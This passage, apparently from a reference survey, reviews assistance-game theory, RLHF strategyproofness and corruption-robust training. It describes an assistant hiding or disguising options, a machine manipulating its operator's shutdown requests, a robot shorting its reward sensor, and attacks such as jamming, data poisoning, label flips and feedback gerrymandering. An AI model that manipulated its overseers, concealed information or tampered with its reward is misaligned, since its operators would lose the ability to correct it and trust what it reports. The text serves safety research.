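| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human can see only the first digit of the version number, the machine does best by always asking. The human approves on 2.0 and refuses otherwise, and the expected payoff is 1. If the human can see the whole number, the machine does best by running type A without asking and asking about type B, which raises the expected payoff to 4/3. The machine doesn't ask about type A because the human now refuses only on 1.0, which suits type B but would block a good result with type A.

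Giving the machine less information can also make it ask less often. In another of the paper's examples, an assistant offers to fix a programmer's bugs. Its fixes always help a novice, but they help an expert only when there are many bugs. An assistant that can distinguish "few", "some" and "many" bugs asks first unless there are many. One that can't distinguish "some" from "many" asks only when there are few, because acting on the combined category is worth slightly more than asking about it. The expected payoff falls from 11/6 to 5/3.

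Limited messages have similar effects. If the machine can send everything it has observed, it can always ask, and if the human can send everything they have observed, the machine never needs to ask. But a channel too narrow to carry all of these observations can make the machine ask less often than it would with no channel. In one constructed game, the machine always asks when it can send no messages, but almost never asks when it can choose between two.

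Taking messages away can also make the machine ask less often, which is the closest the paper comes to jamming. In its example, when the human can send a single yes-or-no signal, the machine asks 40% of the time and the expected payoff is 1.3. Without the signal, the machine asks 20% of the time and the expected payoff is 1. In the other 80% of cases, it switches itself off rather than acting without asking.

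People may have reason to object when these machines don't ask, even though the machines choose whatever gives the human the highest payoff. According to the paper, the payoff function may leave out part of what people want, such as keeping control, and designers can decide to give up some payoff to protect what it omits. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* adapts this game and penalizes first moves that permanently remove later options. A machine that put deference first would presumably always ask in the File Deletion Game and accept a payoff of 1 instead of 7/4.

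It is an open question how often such cases come up in practice. Finding the best pair of strategies is also NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all large problems. Real systems may therefore behave differently from the ideal players in the theorems.

### Jamming the link and fooling the sensors

The File Deletion Game has no attacker, but its payoff table is enough to work out what one could do. The figures below are original to this reference and assume that both partners keep playing as they would without an attacker.

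| What the attacker does | Machine always asks | Machine asks only about modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 7/4 |
| Jams the link, where silence means "no" | 0 | 1/2 |
| Makes all code look like legacy code to the machine | 1 | 1/2 |
| Makes each kind of code look like the other to the machine | 1 | −1/4 |
| Makes every system look like 2.0 to the human | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A machine that sometimes acts alone does better under jamming, because it can still run legacy code. When an attacker fools the machine's sensors, always asking the human works better, because the human's answer does not depend on what the machine saw. Neither strategy helps much when the attacker fools the human.

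Asking every time becomes the better strategy only if an attacker fools the sensors fairly often. If the attacker disguises modern code as legacy code with probability f, the more independent machine has an expected payoff of 7/4 − 5f/4, which falls below 1, the payoff from always asking, only when f is above 60%. Different payoffs would give a different threshold. But designers have reason to build different machines depending on whether they expect jamming or decoys, and an adversary who learns which machine they built can choose the attack it wasn't designed for.

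### Hiding things for the human's benefit

A machine that acts without asking does not interfere with what the human observes. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) asked whether a perfectly aligned assistant would ever have reason to make those observations worse.

An action *interferes with observations* if the assistant could have taken another action that had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but left the human better informed. One observation leaves the human better informed than another if someone could produce the second from the first without knowing the true state of the world, for instance by crossing out details or adding noise, but could not produce the first from the second in this way.

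An assistant with no private information never needs to interfere if the human plays optimally. In one example, an assistant tries to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics processors, on a computer that keeps no logs, and the installation works half the time. Running an experiment afterwards is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it didn't, so a human who can't tell does better not to run it. The best assistant turns logging on first. The human then runs the experiment only after a success, and the expected payoff rises from 0 to 1/2. Emmons and colleagues contrast this with training on human ratings, because earlier work had shown that such training can reward a system for hiding error messages.

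An aligned assistant can have a reason to hide information when it knows something the human doesn't. Suppose the human asks for a list of available CUDA versions, and only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with the other software on the computer. The assistant can't send messages, but it can remove versions from the list. Its best strategy is to hide every incompatible version, so that whatever the human picks will work. If the assistant could tell the human what it knows, it wouldn't need to hide anything. The theorem behind this assumes an unlimited channel that takes the human no time or effort to use. Emmons and colleagues expect interference to matter in practice even for assistants that can send text, because reading takes time and people and machines sometimes misunderstand each other.

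An assistant may also interfere to find out what the human wants. In one example, a human is choosing between two computers for a job. The human cares a lot about whether a computer is built around graphics processors or ordinary ones, and only slightly about the brand of chip. Both computers use ordinary processors, so if the assistant described them honestly, the human's choice would reveal only the brand preference. The assistant instead disguises one as a graphics machine, watches which the human picks, and uses what it learns when it later has to choose on the human's behalf.

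This incentive disappears if the human and the assistant can both send messages, but not if only the assistant can, because the human has the missing information. It would also disappear if the human used their choice as a code, picking computer 1 to mean "I prefer graphics processors" regardless of what they thought of that computer. Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible, since both sides would have to agree on the code beforehand.

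Human error gives the assistant another reason to withhold information. For example, a user chooses between two settings for a command. The wrong one is worth 0, and the right one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The full manual explains which setting is right and what it is worth, while a short summary explains only which is right. Under the exponential model of human error, people choose more reliably when the gap in value between the options is larger. A user who reads only the summary expects a gap of 4. A user who reads the manual sometimes learns that the gap is only 1 and, at one error level in the model, then picks the wrong setting 27% of the time. At that error level, the user gets 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, so the assistant should withhold the manual. This can happen even if neither side has private information, so a message channel would not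 help. The incentive disappears if the human makes no mistakes.

Emmons and colleagues also ran a simulation with five products, each worth the sum of two random numbers. The human sees one number for every product, and the assistant sees the other number for some of them. The assistant can hide products before the human chooses. Over 30,000 trials in each setting, when the assistant had no private information, hiding products only did harm. The more it knew, the more products it was worth hiding. When the human chose almost at random, the best assistant hid four of the five, in effect making the choice itself.

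### What the human can still believe

Emmons and colleagues prove that when an assistant hides information, a human who knows the rules of the game and the assistant's strategy can still form *calibrated* beliefs, meaning that things the human considers 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. The human does this by applying Bayes' rule, treating the assistant's behaviour as part of the process that produces the observations. Hiding information then makes the human less certain but not systematically wrong, which is why Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception".

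The result also holds when the assistant changes its strategy between games by a rule the human knows. It holds, too, when the human has only a probability for each possible strategy, as long as those probabilities are calibrated.

Someone who knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible CUDA versions learns from the shortened list which versions will work, while someone who knows nothing about its strategy just sees fewer versions. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole strategies instead of single actions, and prove that there is always a best pair of strategies without this kind of interference.

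### A wrong guess about a distorted answer

The human also needs to get accurate information to the machine, and a machine can distort that information by manipulating the human. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, give an example in which an operator has preference 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. Preference 0 means the operator wants the machine off. The machine first decides whether to manipulate the operator, then receives the operator's request and chooses 0, 1 or 2 itself. Switching off is worth 0. If the machine stays on, the right action is worth 1 and a wrong one −1, plus a bonus if it manipulated the operator. A machine that doesn't manipulate the operator and obeys the request earns 2/3 on average.

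Manipulation shifts the operator's report by one step, so 0 becomes 1, 1 becomes 2, and 2 becomes 0. A machine that knows this can reverse the shift, do what the operator wants every time, and also collect the bonus.

But suppose manipulation actually moves the report by two steps, while the machine still assumes one. An operator who wants the machine off will then say 2, and the machine will subtract one and carry out action 1. The machine never does what the operator wants. Carey and Everitt put the expected result at −2/3, which is worse than switching the machine off. This figure holds only if the bonus is very small. With the one-point bonus in their diagram, the result would be 0, still below the 2/3 from plain obedience.

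The size of the bonus also determines how sure the machine must be of its model before manipulation is worth the risk. If the bonus is 0.1, manipulation gains about 0.07 when the model is right and loses about 1.27 when it is wrong, so the machine should manipulate only if it is more than 95% sure. An adversary could exploit this without impersonating the operator, by poisoning the training data so that the machine becomes 96% sure of the wrong shift.

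Carey and Everitt also prove that, under four conditions, a machine in an assistance game will shut down whenever shutting down is better, judged by what the human knows. The machine must be able to infer the human's preferences from what it observes, its decision to shut down must take effect, the human must never ask for shutdown needlessly, and the machine must know everything the human has observed. The last condition fails when the human has private information about the world.

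They propose a stricter standard that doesn't depend on the machine guessing correctly. The machine must obey every order to shut down, and must be safe to shut down at any time. It must also keep the human *vigilant*, meaning the human asks for shutdown whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, given the available information. A machine that meets this standard does no harm on average. Vigilance is the hard part, because checking it requires knowing what the human values, and a designer who knew that would have much less need for the human's instructions. An outsider can also undermine vigilance without tampering with the machine, by misleading the human about what the machine is doing.

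### Adding an outsider

None of these models contains an adversary. The human and the machine want the same thing and know the rules of the game, and the human doesn't deliberately lie about their wishes. The failures described above therefore occur even under the best conditions, and the theorems don't show how much worse things get when someone else is lying. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) extends the off-switch game to several agents. It obtains deference in particular cases by giving the agents specific beliefs about which game they are playing and how rational the human is. An outsider who could change those beliefs might undo the deference.

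Some of the results do apply to attacks. When an assistant and a human can freely exchange messages, the assistant doesn't need to hide things to inform the human or learn their preferences. If an attacker jams the link and both partners know it, that need can return even though nobody's goals have changed. A supervisor also can't treat a missing question or a shortened list as proof that someone has hijacked the assistant, since an aligned one may behave the same way.

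An attacker can use this to hide tampering. Suppose users have learned that the assistant removes incompatible versions from the list. If an attacker alters the list so that only incompatible versions remain, those users will choose a bad version, and the ones who understand the assistant best will be the most confident that the list is safe.

The reassuring results are harder to apply. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* proves that extra information never lowers the payoff when both partners play optimally, but this covers only observations whose reliability they both know, so a forged photograph doesn't count as extra information. Calibrated beliefs likewise depend on the human knowing the strategy of whoever controls what they see, or at least having sound probabilities for it. A developer can publish an assistant's strategy, but an adversary has an incentive to keep theirs secret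 and to change it once the human works it out.

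## Theorems on people who misreport what they want

When an assistance game has only one principal, that person has no reason to lie to the robot, but people who share a machine and want different things often have one. Suppose three flatmates want their home at 18, 20 and 25 degrees, and a machine sets the thermostat to the average of their requests. If all three are honest, it sets the thermostat to 21. If the other two stay honest, the flatmate who wants 25 can get it by asking for 37.

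This flatmate is an *insider*, someone whose wishes the machine should count but who misstates them. An *outsider* has no legitimate say, and forges or alters evidence of the wishes that should count. An insider has to live with what the machine does, so a designer can try to make honesty serve the insider's interests. An outsider may want nothing the designer can offer, but the designer can discard an outsider's messages without wronging anyone.

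### Several principals and one machine

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the assistance game to any number of people. Each person has a private reward function, and the robot tries to maximize some combination of these functions, such as their sum. First the people demonstrate what they want by acting, and then the robot acts for everyone. Each person cares about the results of both stages.

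A rule for turning demonstrations into robot behaviour is *straightforward* if everyone has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. Under any other rule, people sometimes gain by watching each other and adjusting what they show. Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that a deterministic voting rule is straightforward only if one person dictates the result or the rule allows only two outcomes. Fickinger and colleagues show that the same limit applies to robots if people care little about the demonstration stage compared with what the robot does later. Letting the robot choose partly by chance adds little, since a straightforward rule must then be a lottery over two-outcome rules and rules that put one person in charge.

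A voter choosing between two outcomes does best by backing the one they prefer. With three outcomes, a voter whose favourite is losing may do better by backing their second choice, depending on how the others vote.

The flatmates would have no reason to misreport if the machine chose the middle request instead of the average. It would then pick 20. The flatmate who wants 25 would change nothing by asking for more, and would make the room colder by asking for less than 20. Gibbard's theorem doesn't rule this out because it covers people who may have any preferences, while each flatmate wants a temperature as close as possible to their favourite. Fickinger and colleagues think that preferences in real tasks rarely follow such a simple pattern.

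They also tested a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning on a 5-by-6 grid with three features. Two simulated people each show the robot one path. The robot pools the paths, infers a single reward function and follows the best path for it. The second person values the first two features at 0.9 and 1 and the third at 0. When the first person values only the first feature, the second does best by honestly showing their favourite path. When the first person values only the third feature, the researchers' program found a misleading path that served the second person better. This misleading path changed both the reward function the robot inferred and the path it followed.

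Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) explain how the trick works in a follow-up also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*. This inference method finds a reward function whose best behaviour meets each feature as often as the average demonstration does, so a liar overshoots to shift the average, as the flatmate does. If one person visits blue squares 5 times and the other wants the robot to visit them 20 times, the second should visit them 35 times, which makes the average 20. They also prove that a computer can find the best misleading path efficiently, so the difficulty of the calculation doesn't prevent this kind of lying. However, the liar needs to know what the other person will demonstrate. The grid is also a single small example, so it doesn't show how often lying benefits the liar in practice.

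### When lying has a price

Gibbard's theorem applies here because the demonstrations hardly matter to the people giving them. Fickinger and colleagues also studied the case where the demonstrations do matter. In their model, people take turns pulling one of several levers on a machine, and each lever is worth a fixed amount to each person. The robot sees which levers they pull but not what they gain, and then pulls one lever itself, once.

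Suppose a person's best lever is worth 0.5 and the next best 0.3. Each misleading pull loses at least 0.2, so three lose at least 0.6, which is more than they could gain because the robot's final choice can't be worth more than 0.5. In general, let R be the value of the person's best lever and Δ its lead over the next best. If the person has more than R ÷ ((1 − γ)Δ) turns, any strategy that is honest less than a fraction γ of the time is worse than complete honesty. In this example, if there are more than 25 turns, lying more than 10% of the time is worse than never lying.

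In some cases, people gain nothing by lying. Suppose the robot records the lever each person pulled most often and picks the lever with the most supporters. If everyone's best lever is worth less than 0.6 and beats the next by more than 0.1, honesty is always best once each person has more than 12 turns. This rule has no dictator and allows more than two outcomes, but Gibbard's theorem doesn't apply because casting a vote now has consequences of its own.

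Smaller costs also help. Suppose three voters choose among three options, with ties broken at random. One voter values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other two vote for that voter's second and third choices. An honest vote produces a three-way tie, worth 1/3 on average, while switching to the second choice secures 0.4. But if voting for an option also means living with it for one turn, switching loses 0.1 to gain about 0.07. The follow-up calculates that this cost cuts the share of possible preferences that ever reward lying from 1/3 to 1/9. The first paper gives 1/9 as the share that the cost protects, but a geometric check supports the follow-up's figure, which means the cost protects 2/9.

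Honest demonstrations can still lead to a poor decision. If one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0 and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6, the middle option has the highest total. Neither person will ever choose it, so a robot that sees only favourites won't learn that it is a good compromise. Fickinger and colleagues suggest that the robot carry out each person's choice only the first time they make it, which gives people a reason to reveal their whole ranking.

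The follow-up discusses Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. Pranksters taught it to make racist remarks in less than 24 hours. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where offensive messages have consequences for the sender. This is plausible for pranksters, but if someone steals a work account, its owner faces the consequences instead. The theorems that assume liars face consequences for lying therefore protect against insiders but not against this kind of outsider.

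### Ratings that train language models

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people say which of two answers from a model they prefer. Developers usually train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the first model so that its answers score well with the second.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that labelers, the people who do the comparing, have reason to lie once they understand how the developer combines their answers. Earlier work found that the standard method of combining answers behaves like a Borda count, an election in which each option earns points for its rank on each ballot. Voters in such elections can gain by ranking their favourite's strongest rival last.

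Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, worked out how much harm misreporting can do. In their model, k labelers each compare n pairs of answers. Each labeler's reward is a weighted sum of d known features, and the developer wants the highest average reward across labelers. With one existing method, a single labeler who lies can bring this average close to zero even when an average near the maximum was possible. In the example used in the proof, the liar pretends to care strongly about a feature that nobody cares about.

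A method is *strategyproof* if a labeler never does better by lying than by being honest. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method with k labelers achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average value, and loses at least (k − 1)/k on a scale from 0 to 1. The proof turns the training method into a voting rule and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which again leaves only dictators and two-outcome rules. For example, suppose one of ten labelers is a dictator who values answer A at 1 and answer B at 0.99, while the other nine value A at 0 and B at 1. The method picks A, with an average of 0.1, when B would have averaged 0.999.

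The worst case is less alarming if the developer can adjust each feature of the model's behaviour independently. Each feature then works like a thermostat, and taking the middle value helps. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose estimating every labeler's weights, taking the median weight for each feature, and choosing the behaviour that does best under the least favourable medians that fit the data. Leaving out constants, logarithms and factors for how well the comparisons cover the possible behaviours, the bounds are:

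- most a labeler can gain by lying: √(d/n)
- loss compared with the best possible average: √(d/k) + k√(d/n)

Quadrupling the number of comparisons per labeler halves the upper limit on what a liar can gain. Adding labelers shrinks the first part of the loss but increases the second, so doubling the number of labelers requires four times as many comparisons from each to keep the second part steady. The first part also depends on the median being close to the average. A small group with intense preferences would shift the average but might not change the median.

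*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) later traced the opportunity to manipulate to labelers' ability to misstate how strongly they prefer an answer. Under the usual exponential model, people who slightly prefer an answer choose it only slightly more often, so a labeler can fake a strong preference by choosing it every time. The paper shows that if labelers can misstate only which answer they prefer, and not how strongly, the standard method approaches a strategyproof rule that decides each issue by a separate vote.

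Developers could also pay labelers to answer honestly. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) designs a system in which honest workers earn more influence or money over time than dishonest ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes older payment schemes that can elicit honest opinions even when nobody can check the answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical. Payments are also unlikely to sway a labeler who cares more about the model than about the money.

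### Forged ratings

Strategyproof training gives a saboteur no reason to hide a wish for sabotage, but it still counts that wish along with everyone else's. Research on outside attackers therefore borrows an approach from robust statistics. This approach assumes that a limited part of the data is bad, regardless of what the attacker wants.

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) gives methods with provable guarantees for a dataset in which someone has corrupted a fraction ε of the comparisons, by flipping the preferences or altering the examples. The methods estimate a range of plausible reward functions and choose the behaviour with the highest worst-case reward across that range.

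Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, assume that an attacker has flipped at most K of N comparisons, and that the developer knows K but not which ones. For a simple class of models, the distortion from a flip depends only on how different the two answers are, so the developer can calculate it before training. One of their methods deletes the K comparisons where a flip would do most damage, whether or not anyone has touched them. If S is the total impact of the deleted comparisons and δ is the largest impact among the rest, each training step differs from a step on the full, clean data by at most

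(Kδ + S)/N + Kδ/(N − K)

This limits the damage but doesn't show that deleting comparisons reduces it. By the same reasoning, ordinary training with no deletions has a limit of S/N, which is never higher than the limit with deletions. If every comparison has the same impact and the attacker flips 100 out of 10,000, the limit with deletions is about three times as high, because deleting honest comparisons can also distort training. The case for the method therefore rests on experiments. On three datasets, Yang and colleagues found that it helped most when the flips were concentrated on high-impact comparisons.

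A small K doesn't guarantee small damage. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) report in *LLM Hypnosis* that a single ordinary user, using only prompts and upvotes or downvotes, can change a model's behaviour for everyone.

Someone can also steer a model using only honest ratings, by choosing who rates what. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) simulated this in *Feedback Gerrymandering*, using real judgments of chatbot safety from 104 people. Each person rated three answers and each answer got three ratings. The simulated organizer used past ratings to assign each answer to people likely to call it unsafe, without changing anyone's workload or the gender balance. In one split of the data, this raised the share of new answers that the trained model flagged as unsafe from 15.64% to 72.37%, but in another it raised the share only from 0% to 5.02%. Neither strategyproofness nor a limit on flipped labels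 helps here, because every rating is honest. In a similar test with ratings of road hazards, assigning some items by a rule that ignored past ratings reduced the organizer's influence.

### Cross-checking a corrupted reward

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies a more general problem, in which a machine's reward signal may be wrong for any reason, such as a software bug, a deceived supervisor or someone hijacking the channel. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reward.

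If the corruption can take any form, every machine has some case in which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible machine could lose. The proof pairs each world with another in which good states are bad and bad states are good, and in which the corruption hides the difference exactly. The machine receives the same input in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both and misses in one whatever it gains in the other.

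Even when only a few states are corrupt, a machine that treats its observed reward only as evidence of the true reward, and uses Bayes' rule, can lose nearly everything, as Everitt and colleagues prove. With 100 states that might be corrupt, it can miss 99% of the available reward. It eventually settles on whichever state looks best, and in the worst case that state is corrupt. Everitt and colleagues describe assistance games as one way to build this kind of machine.

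Cross-checking helps much more. Suppose at most q states give false readings. The machine can learn the true reward of every state if it can observe each one either from a state known to be reliable or from more than 2q states. If q is 2, five observing states are enough, because at least three of the five readings are true, so the majority is correct.

Ordinary reinforcement learning can't use this method, because the machine learns a state's reward only while it is in that state and can't check it from any other. A robot in an assistance game does somewhat better, because a human's action also reveals something about the states it leads to, but the robot may still have too few observations of each state. In one example, the robot always misreads the human's action in one of two states. It can't tell whether the human likes that state or the reading is false. If it considers false readings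 unlikely, it stays in the wrong state forever. Everitt and colleagues expect machines to be safest if they combine several kinds of evidence, such as people's behavior, stories about what people value, and careful evaluations in a laboratory.

The theorem makes no assumption about who caused the corruption, so it covers both insiders and outsiders. But someone has to choose q, and an adversary may be able to corrupt many readings at once. If five screens in a headquarters all draw on the same hacked database, their agreement is no stronger evidence than a single reading.

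When cross-checking isn't possible, a machine can make itself harder to predict by choosing at random among many states that look good. Everitt and colleagues show that this loses at most about 6% of the available reward if 0.1% of states are corrupt. The result assumes that good states are common and that the machine can stay in any of them. Choosing at random offers little protection when only one action is right.

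### Goals, mistakes and lies

These defences suit different liars, so a designer needs some idea of who might be lying.

| Defence | Whom it covers | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations with consequences | Insiders | The liar bears the consequences |
| Median of labelers' estimated weights | Insiders | Many comparisons per person and independent features |
| Training that tolerates corrupted comparisons | Outsiders, or insiders who flip labels | A known limit on the number of bad comparisons |
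| Cross-checking | Anyone | A reliable source, or enough sources to outvote the false ones |

Watching how someone behaves will not settle what they want. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) split behaviour into a reward function and a *planner*, which turns a person's goals into actions and includes their biases and mistakes. They prove that any behaviour fits any reward function, given a suitable planner. Russell's losing chess player, for example, could have wanted to lose. More observation wouldn't help, because the proof holds even if the machine knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

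Choosing the simplest of the explanations that fit equally well, as scientists often do, doesn't work here either. Reversing both the goal and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and makes the explanation barely longer. Some of the simplest explanations are absurd, such as that the person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones, and their measure of simplicity depends on the choice of programming language. The problem of reversed goals doesn't depend on that conjecture.

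People nevertheless infer each other's goals fairly well. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that humans must share assumptions, not learned from observation alone, about what people tend to want and the mistakes they make. A machine needs some of these assumptions too, and its designers have to supply them.

Lying makes it harder to infer what people want, because asking for one thing to get another is one more way a person's goals could lead to a request. Suppose an operator always asks a planning system for the long truck route. The operator may be unusually cautious, wrong about the state of the short road, or paid by the mile. The requests would be identical in all three cases, and someone else could forge them. If the system assumes that strange requests are probably lies, it will also overrule honest people with unusual needs. For example, a flatmate who asks for the heating to be set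 to 37 degrees is surely exaggerating, but one who asks for 25 may be honest and have poor circulation.

To tell these cases apart, the system needs evidence besides the requests, such as an independent report on the road or a choice that would leave a liar worse off. Authentication can expose a forger who impersonates the operator, but it cannot expose a lying contractor who is paid by the mile, because the contractor logs in with a valid password.

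## Experiments with assistants that are unsure of the goal

For years, researchers tested assistance games only on toy problems with small grids and about ten possible goals. Bigger problems seemed too hard to solve. *The Oversight Game* cites an earlier proof that choosing the assistant's best action is PSPACE-complete, which means computer scientists expect that no fast general method exists. An assistant also needs a realistic model of how people behave.

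Since 2025, several groups have built assistants for larger tasks and tested them with people who are clumsy, inattentive or hard to interpret, but almost never with people who lie.

### Building a house from a hidden plan

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built an assistant for Minecraft, a block-building video game. The player sees a blueprint of a house, while the assistant sees only the player's actions. They share a reward of 1 for each correct block they place or remove and −1 for each mistake. The building space measures 11 by 10 by 10 blocks and there are ten block types, counting air, which allows more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The task is easier than one might expect from that number, because the assistant predicts the block at each location separately instead of comparing whole houses. However, it still has to help with houses it never saw in training.

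PPO, a standard trial-and-error training method, failed to train a useful assistant. A simulated player working alone completed 70.8% of a house. The basic PPO assistant contributed nothing on average, and the best tuned version built 7.2% of the house. An assistant that doesn't know the plan places mostly wrong blocks at first, so it learns to do almost nothing.

AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by looking ahead through possible moves. AlphaZero can look ahead because it knows the rules and who has won. An assistant doesn't know what the player will do next or which blocks are right, so a neural network predicts both. At each step of the search, the program:

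1. picks a promising action for the assistant;
2. draws a likely human action from the network's predictions;
3. scores the result by averaging over the blocks that might belong at each location.

After simulating many futures, the assistant favours the action its search tried most often. Training also compares the network's predictions with the player's real actions and the true blueprint.

With this assistant, the simulated player completed 79.8% of the house and needed 158 block actions instead of 200. The assistant built 27.0% of the house itself. It did just as well when the researchers switched off the search after training.

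AssistanceZero has no guarantee of how close it gets to the best possible play. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* proves one for a simpler setting, where a human and an assistant interact many times and both follow suitable learning rules. In the long run, they earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best joint plan would earn. The paper also proves that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable.

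### Simulated players and real ones

The Minecraft assistant trains with a simulated player, so Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions and compared eight ways of simulating them. Real people finished 25% of a house in three minutes. A simulated player that simply maximized reward finished 79%, and one that only imitated the recordings finished 9%. The best simulation, which combined imitation with looking ahead, finished 26%.

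The researchers then paired every assistant with every simulated player. Assistants that had trained with the reward-maximizing players did worst. A wrong model of people therefore makes an assistant less useful even when everyone is honest.

They also compared the assistance game with two kinds of imitation. One assistant learned to predict a builder's next action, much as a code-completion tool predicts the next line. The other started from the first and then learned to copy an expert human helper.

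| Assistant | Human actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder | 240 | 2.3% |
| Copies an expert helper | 241 | 2.9% |
| Assistance game | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then each built a house alone, with the copying assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human, in random order. They rated the helpfulness of the copying assistant at 1.7 on a five-point scale, AssistanceZero at 3.1 and the human at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

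Laidlaw and colleagues did not train an assistant on human ratings. They argue that people would struggle to rate single moves, since more than half of an assistant's actions in the game are movement. That is a reasonable justification, but the experiment therefore shows an advantage over imitation without comparing their approach to reinforcement learning from human feedback.

### Does the game remove the reason to deceive?

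The paper claims that training on human feedback gives assistants an incentive to deceive, and that assistance games remove it. The Minecraft assistant, for example, gains nothing by making a bad wall look good. In experiments that Emmons and colleagues cite, training on human feedback taught language models to mislead people.

This works in Minecraft because the training program has the blueprint and can check every block, but most tasks have no blueprint. For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest giving a simulated user a written task and having another language model judge whether the assistant completed it. The assistant would then get no reward for fooling the user, but it could still get one for fooling the judge, and they claim only that it would have "less incentive for deception". No experiment in the paper measures deception by either kind of assistant.

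Emmons and colleagues describe feedback training as one algorithm for solving assistance games. If that is right, the protection comes from a reward that the assistant can't fake, and calling the training an assistance game adds no further protection.

The claim also covers only machines that deceive people. Players in the study particularly liked how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When it built walls too high and the player broke one block, it worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks. An intruder who could break a block in the player's name might cause it to demolish a good wall in the same way, but the researchers didn't test this.

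### Ordinary movements that make a robot fail

An older study did include a hostile player in the game. In *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier*, He, Erickson and colleagues (2023) simulated a robot arm that scratches an itch on a seated person's arm. Only the person knows where the itch is. The robot earns reward for scratching there and loses reward for touching the person anywhere else. After training with one simulated person, the robot succeeded almost every time.

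It is easy to break such a robot with wild flailing, but few patients flail. He and colleagues wanted movements that looked ordinary and still made the robot fail. Their method, called RIGID, trains a new simulated person to maximize

−(robot's reward) − λ × (difference from the original person's movements)

A second network measures the difference by learning to tell the new movements from the original ones. The new person does anything that hurts the robot's performance when λ is zero, and moves almost exactly like the original person when λ is large. RIGID repeats this for many values of λ and plots how natural the resulting movements are against how badly the robot does. The outer edge of the plot is the *natural-adversarial frontier*, and a smaller area under it means a more robust robot.

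The search found many failures among movements that the second network classified as the original person's 40% to 80% of the time. To check the frontier, the researchers had eight novices use the robot in virtual reality, and one of the researchers deliberately tried to make it fail. RIGID had found movements at least as natural and at least as damaging as theirs. Fifteen novices also compared RIGID's movements with real users' movements that the network scored as equally natural, and saw little difference.

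Training on the failures helped, cutting the area from 0.630 to 0.473 while the robot still succeeded every time with the ordinary simulated person. An existing method that varied the simulated people during training cut the area to 0.584, but success fell to 83%. He and colleagues write that another existing method, PALM, also improved robustness, but their table lists its area as 0.668, slightly worse than ordinary training.

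He and colleagues were looking for accidents, but a saboteur who wants to avoid suspicion would solve the same problem. A robot that watches only for strange behaviour would miss many of these failures. Because the network that judges naturalness has no memory, the search mostly finds awkward positions, and the study provides little evidence about deception that someone builds up over time. "Natural" also means similar to a simulated person, who may not move like a real patient.

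### A robot that treats actions as lessons

A robot can also fail because it misunderstands why someone acted. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* illustrates this with a person and a robot who build a shape from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person and the robot each add one. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block is worth 1 point and each wrong one −1.

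Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.2 for A, and the person, who wants A, puts a block at the side. Someone who wanted A would always do this. Someone who wanted B would do it half the time, because for B the order doesn't matter. Bayes' rule gives:

belief in A = 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3

The robot still assigns B a higher probability, so it puts its block on top and completes B. It would also have completed B if the person had started with the top block, so the person has no way to get A. The paper proves that this happens whenever the starting probability of A is below 1/3, no matter how rational the robot assumes the person to be.

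The proposed remedy is a robot that assumes the person is teaching it. It also assumes the person knows that robots occasionally make mistakes. A person who wants B would then do slightly better to place the top block first, because this removes the robot's doubt and makes a mistake less likely. So if the person places a side block first, the robot concludes that they want A, and its belief in A rises from 0.2 to 1. The person gets the shape they want, whether it is A or B.

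The paper proves that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible pair of strategies if every goal has its own signal and sending it loses nothing. The calculation is also fast. But the proof assumes a perfectly rational person who notices tiny advantages, and the paper tests the method by calculating the robot's beliefs in the block task, without human participants.

People may simply build without trying to teach. The paper's payoffs, with a starting probability of 0.2 for A, give these averages:

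| Robot | Person teaches | Person just builds |
|---|---|---|
| Reads actions literally | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Reads actions as lessons | 2 | 1.2 |

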